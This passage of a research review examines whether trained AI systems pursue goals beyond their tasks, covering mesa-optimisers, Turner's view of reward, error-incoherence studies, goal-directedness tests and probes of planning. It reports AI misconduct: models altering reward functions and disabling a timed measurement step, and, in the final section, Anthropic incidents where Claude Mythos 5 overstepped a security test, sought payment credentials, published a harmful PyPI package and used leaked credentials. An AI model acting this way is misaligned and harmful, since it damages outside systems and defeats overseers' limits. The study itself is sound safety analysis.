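The first four predictions can be true of a system that fits Drexler's description of a service. If someone tells a machine to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon, it may open accounts with several airlines, and it may have a reason to keep running until the booking is complete. Once it has the ticket, it no longer has a reason to do either. A machine can still do a lot of damage during one task, but Drexler's limits on tasks and objectives would reduce this danger.

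The last three predictions underlie the fear that a machine would work against people patiently and in secret. No theorem about competence establishes them. Money pumps show at most that an agent's preferences will become more consistent, and consistent preferences can concern only the present task. The theorem about shutdown assumes that the agent already has a reward. To predict that a machine will guard its goals between tasks, one needs evidence that training gave it goals that last beyond a single task.

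Shutdown is the hardest case to interpret, because a machine could resist it either to finish its task or to keep itself running. If a machine blocks its off switch halfway through a booking, an observer cannot tell which reason applies. The observer would learn more by giving it a chance to disable the switch after the booking is complete, when finishing the task can no longer be the reason.

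## What trained AI systems do

Whether an AI system has goals that outlast its tasks depends on what training has put into it. Training is an optimisation process, but its product need not optimise anything, just as a bottle cap can be designed through optimisation without being an optimiser. A network's high score on the measure its developers trained it on shows that the training worked, but we need other evidence to tell what the network pursues, if anything.

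Training can produce a learned optimiser, a model that itself searches for ways to meet an objective. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who named such models "mesa-optimisers" in 2019, pointed out that the learned objective may differ from the one the developers trained for. Suppose a network learns to solve mazes in which the exit is always the only red object. It might learn a set of turning habits, or it might plan a route to the exit, or to whatever is red. All of these would score well in training. If the exit were then painted blue and a red lamp placed in a dead end, a network with turning habits would behave much as before, while one that planned routes to red things would take an efficient route to the lamp. Hubinger and colleagues worried especially about a learned optimiser that understood its situation and behaved well in training so that it could pursue its own objective later.

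### What reward does to a model

Textbooks on reinforcement learning usually describe the trained system as trying to maximise its reward. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this confuses reward's effect on a system with the goal the system learns. In the common training methods Turner discusses, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and so strengthens whatever computations led to them.

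Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the steps that came before it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later discover that the button causes this strengthening. But thinking about the button has never earned it reward, so the discovery gives it no motive to press the button. A robot that aims to tidy would even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would strengthen button-pressing and leave it less inclined to tidy.

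Turner calls a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Training favours such systems because they earn a lot of reward, but it equally favours systems that pursue anything that went along with reward, such as the red object in the maze. Like Soares, Turner cites evolution as a precedent.

Some learning algorithms provably arrive at the policy with the highest reward. Turner argues that the proofs rely on conditions that fail outside simple settings. One such condition is that the system tries every possible action, but a robot that did this even once would soon destroy itself. AIXI maximises reward by definition, but Turner knows of no real training method that tends towards AIXI.

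Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, answers the objection that reward hacking by recent models refutes this view by distinguishing two kinds of behaviour. A model may find an unintended way to pass tests, such as writing the expected answers into its program, or it may pursue the score itself by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, altered its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials in a company experiment that gradually nudged it towards doing so.

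Turner describes what people have observed so far as "basically pure specification gaming", the first kind of behaviour. That seems slightly too simple. OpenAI's o3 left its scoring function alone but tampered with the measurement by disabling a step that a timer relied on. However, this does not show that o3 would choose a high score over a fast program if it could have only one of them.

Turner has withdrawn one of the 2022 arguments, which held that reward-seeking was very unlikely to develop early in training because a system would not yet know what reward was. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about it. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that standard training will not produce one spontaneously. The prediction would be wrong if someone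 trained a system in the standard way and found that, across varied tasks, it chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time and interfered with the reward signal to get it. A model's written reasoning is unlikely to establish whether it is seeking reward. "To get higher reward, I should do X" might express a real aim, a loose way of talking about doing well, or a repetition of what people have written about AI.

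Turner's argument does not undermine the advice that builders should choose an objective and optimise it, since reward does produce the rewarded behaviour. But researchers cannot infer the model's aims from the reward function, and have to investigate them separately.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

One way to investigate trained AI systems is to look at their mistakes, which should be consistent if a system pursues the wrong goal and varied if it has no stable goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) observed that people who fear a misaligned superintelligence assume it will be "supercoherent", although humans, apparently the most intelligent animals, are often "a hot mess" of conflicting aims.

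The evidence at that stage was a survey of fifteen people. Four listed AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by how well a single fixed goal would explain their behaviour. Entries that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on how well a single goal explained them. This may show only that simple things are easier to describe. A single goal describes a thermostat better than it describes a large company, even though the company is far better at achieving its aims.

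In 2026, Hägele, Gema and colleagues, in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its results around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes on every attempt, and it approaches 1 as variance accounts for nearly all of the error.

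Suppose a model writes a program 30 times, and each version scores 1 if it passes a test (the correct result) and 0 if it fails.

| Failures in 30 attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues used this version for software tasks. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version based on the probabilities a model gives to the answers, and found that other versions led to similar conclusions.

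The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. The tasks were graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs from real projects, and questions about the models' own inclinations, such as whether they would accept changes to their objectives. The researchers collected at least 30 samples for each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they used ten sets of example questions and made three attempts with each set.

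### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, in every task and model they tested. For example, when they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, its answer changed on almost every attempt, though they chose this case because its variance was among the highest.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question by that question's median reasoning length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence. They made the same comparison for software repairs, using the number of actions, and got the same result. Difficulty therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The arithmetic of the measure can't fully explain the trend either,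 because models failed more often on the questions with long reasoning, and in the table above, failing more often lowers error-incoherence.

The effect of model size was mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the general-knowledge questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made more consistent errors on the easy questions. On the hardest ones, error-incoherence stayed level or rose as models grew, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but for Meta's Llama 3 models error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Across the Qwen3 models, the length of reasoning predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

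Averaging several attempts made errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected in theory, variance fell in proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. For example, a model with a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3 has an error-incoherence of 75%. Averaging 32 attempts would cut the variance to about 0.009 and the error-incoherence to 9%. However, an agent can't average irreversible actions, such as deleting a file. Setting a larger reasoning budget also made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4, but it had much less effect than a model happening to reason for longer.

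### Networks that imitate an optimiser

The same team also trained small networks to behave as optimisers, to find out whether a network learns the right objective before or after it learns to pursue it reliably. The task was to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

The lowest point is b, and A determines the shape of the bowl, which curved 50 times more steeply in one direction than in another. An ordinary program moved downhill from 20,000 random starting points, taking 4,096 small steps of equal length from each. The networks, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict each next step as a string of digits. They then had to produce a whole path themselves, starting each step where their own previous one had ended.

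Here bias measures how far the average finishing point is from b, and variance measures how widely the finishing points scatter. Both fell as the networks grew, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to carry out a long sequence of steps towards it.

The networks always chose their most probable output, so the scatter came from their different starting points rather than from chance. The result therefore concerns reliability across situations, while the other experiments mostly test it over repeated attempts at the same question. Researchers also trained these networks to imitate an optimiser step by step, so the result does not show how often ordinary training produces an optimiser.

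### Whether inconsistent errors count against a goal

Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will often look like industrial accidents. In one of their examples, an AI intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They think this pattern makes AI less likely to steadily pursue an unintended goal, though it could still do so if developers train it for a badly chosen goal.

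The main theoretical argument in Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper is that a language model is a dynamical system, which moves from state to state as it produces text, and very few such systems optimise a fixed objective. The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls this argument vacuous. Very few dynamical systems produce grammatical English either, but language models do because people trained them to. Developers are also working hard to build systems that can pursue difficult tasks for a long time. A more modest claim, that reliable optimisation takes work like any other ability, is still defensible, but it gives no reason to think that developers will fail to achieve it.

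The critic accepts that errors become less consistent as tasks get longer, but mainly disputes the paper's conclusions about model size. For example, larger Gemma 3 models made more consistent errors in four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions. The critic also disputes the lesson drawn from the bowl experiment, arguing that the small networks missed the lowest point because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they had a different target.

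The definition of incoherence is the bigger problem. A model with a tiny variance and a bias a thousand times smaller hardly ever fails, but it counts as incoherent because nearly all of its error is inconsistent, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. A member of the research team conceded in reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The ICLR abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still says "incoherence", but the current version of the paper says "error-incoherence".

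Error-incoherence does not show whether a model's failures resemble one another. For a single pass-or-fail test, it always equals one minus the failure rate, so a rare failure counts as incoherent even if it is deliberate. The model in the last row of the table fails three times in 30, so its error-incoherence is 90% whether it made three unrelated mistakes or planted the same security flaw each time.

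Inconsistent errors are also compatible with pursuing a goal. A chess player who always tries to win may blunder differently in every game, so that most of the error is variance. Another player who is also trying to win may make the same mistake every time because they have misunderstood a rule. A model that hid its objective during tests would give the right answers and leave no errors to analyse.

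Hägele and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Their method requires a known correct result, so it is of little use for studying open-ended or hidden goals. They did not test what causes the inconsistency, and they believe the scoring in their tasks matched what people wanted. Where scoring does not match, they expect the gap between the training objective and the intended one to make up most of the error as models improve, because that part of the error does not shrink with ability.

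The mistakes that mid-2025 models made on hard tasks mostly did not look like steady progress towards some other result. This counts against predicting those mistakes by attributing a single wrong goal to the model, but it is compatible with attributing the assigned goal, which the models pursued imperfectly.

### Whether models use their full ability

A model can also do badly because it does not try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This differs from the measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed, under which a weak system and a lazy one can get the same low score. The new formula is

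GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of choosing at random, and R* is what the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. A model that fully uses its abilities therefore scores 1, even if those abilities are poor.

One task was to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was off by about 10%, so taking several gave a better estimate. To find R*, Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's 17.5 and the model's 16.5. The model's score is then 1.5/2.5, or 0.6.

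In other tasks the models had to divide up to five blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, either by naming the arrangement or by building it. During building, one action in five went wrong at random, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

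Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The most common failing was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when the estimate was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but then took only one. GPT-4o built requested towers almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out which towers to build.

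The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, and also on a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed below its full ability.

The experiments used one toy world and tested only the goal given in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, so a model that stopped measuring early could have been pursuing that goal instead. Everitt and colleagues had to leave out reasoning models, which often invented the results of their actions. The results are therefore a poor guide to current systems such as GPT-6 Astra, which efficiently explored the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

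The distinction between ability and effort will still matter when these particular scores are out of date. A model that can measure accurately but doesn't has an ability it isn't using to pursue any goal, which fits Drexler's description of intelligence as a resource. By Yudkowsky's measure, which counts only results, the same model is a weaker optimiser.

### Maps and plans inside a language model

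A system can take a wrong turn because it has the wrong goal or because it has its own position wrong, and its behaviour alone cannot show which. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both the actions and the internal activity of one model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B. The model was given a complete map of a square grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one step at a time.

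On 7-by-7 grids, 97% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 79% on 15-by-15 grids. It made no mistakes in open grids, but a third of its moves in dense mazes were wrong. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the problem rather than to a familiar layout.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial, a simple case of pursuing a means to an end. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. They suggest that the model had learned from texts about games that keys bring progress, and that this association sometimes overrode the goal in the prompt.

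Arghal and colleagues studied the model's internal activity with probes, small networks trained to predict particular information from a larger network's activations. Just before the model began to reason, a probe identified about 75% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at identifying walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the map the probe recovered. The researchers infer that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

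This is plausible, but some of the matches could be luck, since a map with a few errors will make some bad moves look good. The true map also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the recovered map. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal improved the fit, but a looser description always fits more moves.

Researchers used another probe to predict the model's next ten moves. It got the next move right 42% of the time before the model had reasoned and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. But it was better at longer sequences before the reasoning, when it got all of the next five moves right 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The reasoning seems to replace a rough plan of the route with a firmer choice of the next step.

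A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activations directly, the model's choices changed only if they did so in all the layers at once. Their experiments therefore support the claim that this model contains a rough map and the beginnings of a plan, but don't show that it compares routes and picks the best.

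### Looking ahead in other networks

Researchers have found stronger evidence of planning in networks that play games. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero without its usual search. In positions with a single best line of play, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activity linked to the squares of later moves also worsened the network's choice of current move by an unusual amount, so the network was using information about those later moves.

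Thomas Bush and colleagues reported in 2025 that a network trained by reward on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, forms internal plans for where the boxes will go. When they altered those plans, the network acted differently. Language models also plan over short stretches. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues found that a Claude model writing a rhyming couplet activated possible rhyming words before it began the second line. When they suppressed the planned rhyme, the model wrote a different line that ended in another suitable word.

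These findings matter for the claim about mechanism because they show that training can produce something like search in a network that nobody programmed to search. Millidge's distinction between direct and amortised optimisation therefore does not separate programs from networks. But the evidence covers looking only a few moves or words ahead, mostly in games with fixed rules. A network could also manage some of this by recognising familiar sequences, much as a chess master does, without comparing many alternatives. Nor does planning the next few moves show that a network has an objective beyond the game.

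### Preferences across many choices

If a model had goals of its own, its choices between outcomes should be consistent. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking language models which outcome they preferred in each of many pairs, then fitting a utility function to the answers. The more capable the model, the better a single utility function reproduced its choices. This supports the advice to predict a system's behaviour by attributing preferences to it, at least when the system is answering questions about what it prefers.

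Forced choices can hide gaps in a model's preferences, just as they can in training data, and averaging many answers can make a slight leaning look like a settled view. Sonnet 4's changing answers about being disconnected show how unsettled a model's view can be on a question that matters for safety. Consistent answers also don't show that a model acts on them. It could learn from human writing which outcomes people usually prefer, and reproduce that ranking without trying to bring any of those outcomes about.

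The coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues is better evidence that preferences influence behaviour, though the preference affected only the text the model was writing at the time. Neither consistent preferences nor the theorems about coherence establish whether a goal lasts beyond the present conversation.

### Recklessness in real incidents

Some of the most informative evidence comes from accidents. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve secret information, the "flag", from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

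Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed an email address to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and a phone number to register the address. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

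Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic had taken such statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Its later tests cast doubt on that interpretation. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history, were much more likely to recognise them as coming from real systems. When researchers reran the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish.

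The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model first decided it had reached a replica of the entire internet, and stopped as soon as it realised its mistake. Its stopping was partly luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

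These incidents fit several of the predictions that require only a task, not a lasting goal. Mythos 5 repeatedly worked around obstacles, and it looked for money because money would have helped. An observer who assumed its goal was "get the flag" would have predicted its behaviour far better than one who expected it to be distracted and incoherent. It did not show the slackness that Everitt and colleagues measured in 2025.

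Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between copies or attempts to hide what the models had done. Some models also stopped or tried to stop, which would be odd for a system determined to reach its goal no matter what. But Anthropic was assessing its own models, and METR had not yet finished an independent investigation. The tests also instructed the models to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards. They show how far a model may go in pursuing an assigned task, but less about what it would do without one.

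Anthropic then recreated parts of the incidents to test newer models. In one exercise, where the only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training environments explain the improvement, and it found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In a simulated replication of the PyPI incident, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear how well these rates predict behaviour on real systems.

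The figures also show why the consistency of errors is a poor guide to goals. The newer models did the same kinds of thing as Mythos 5 in pursuit of the flag, only less often. Yet if each harmful attempt counts as a failure, error-incoherence rises from about 20% for Mythos 5 to about 70% for the newer models.
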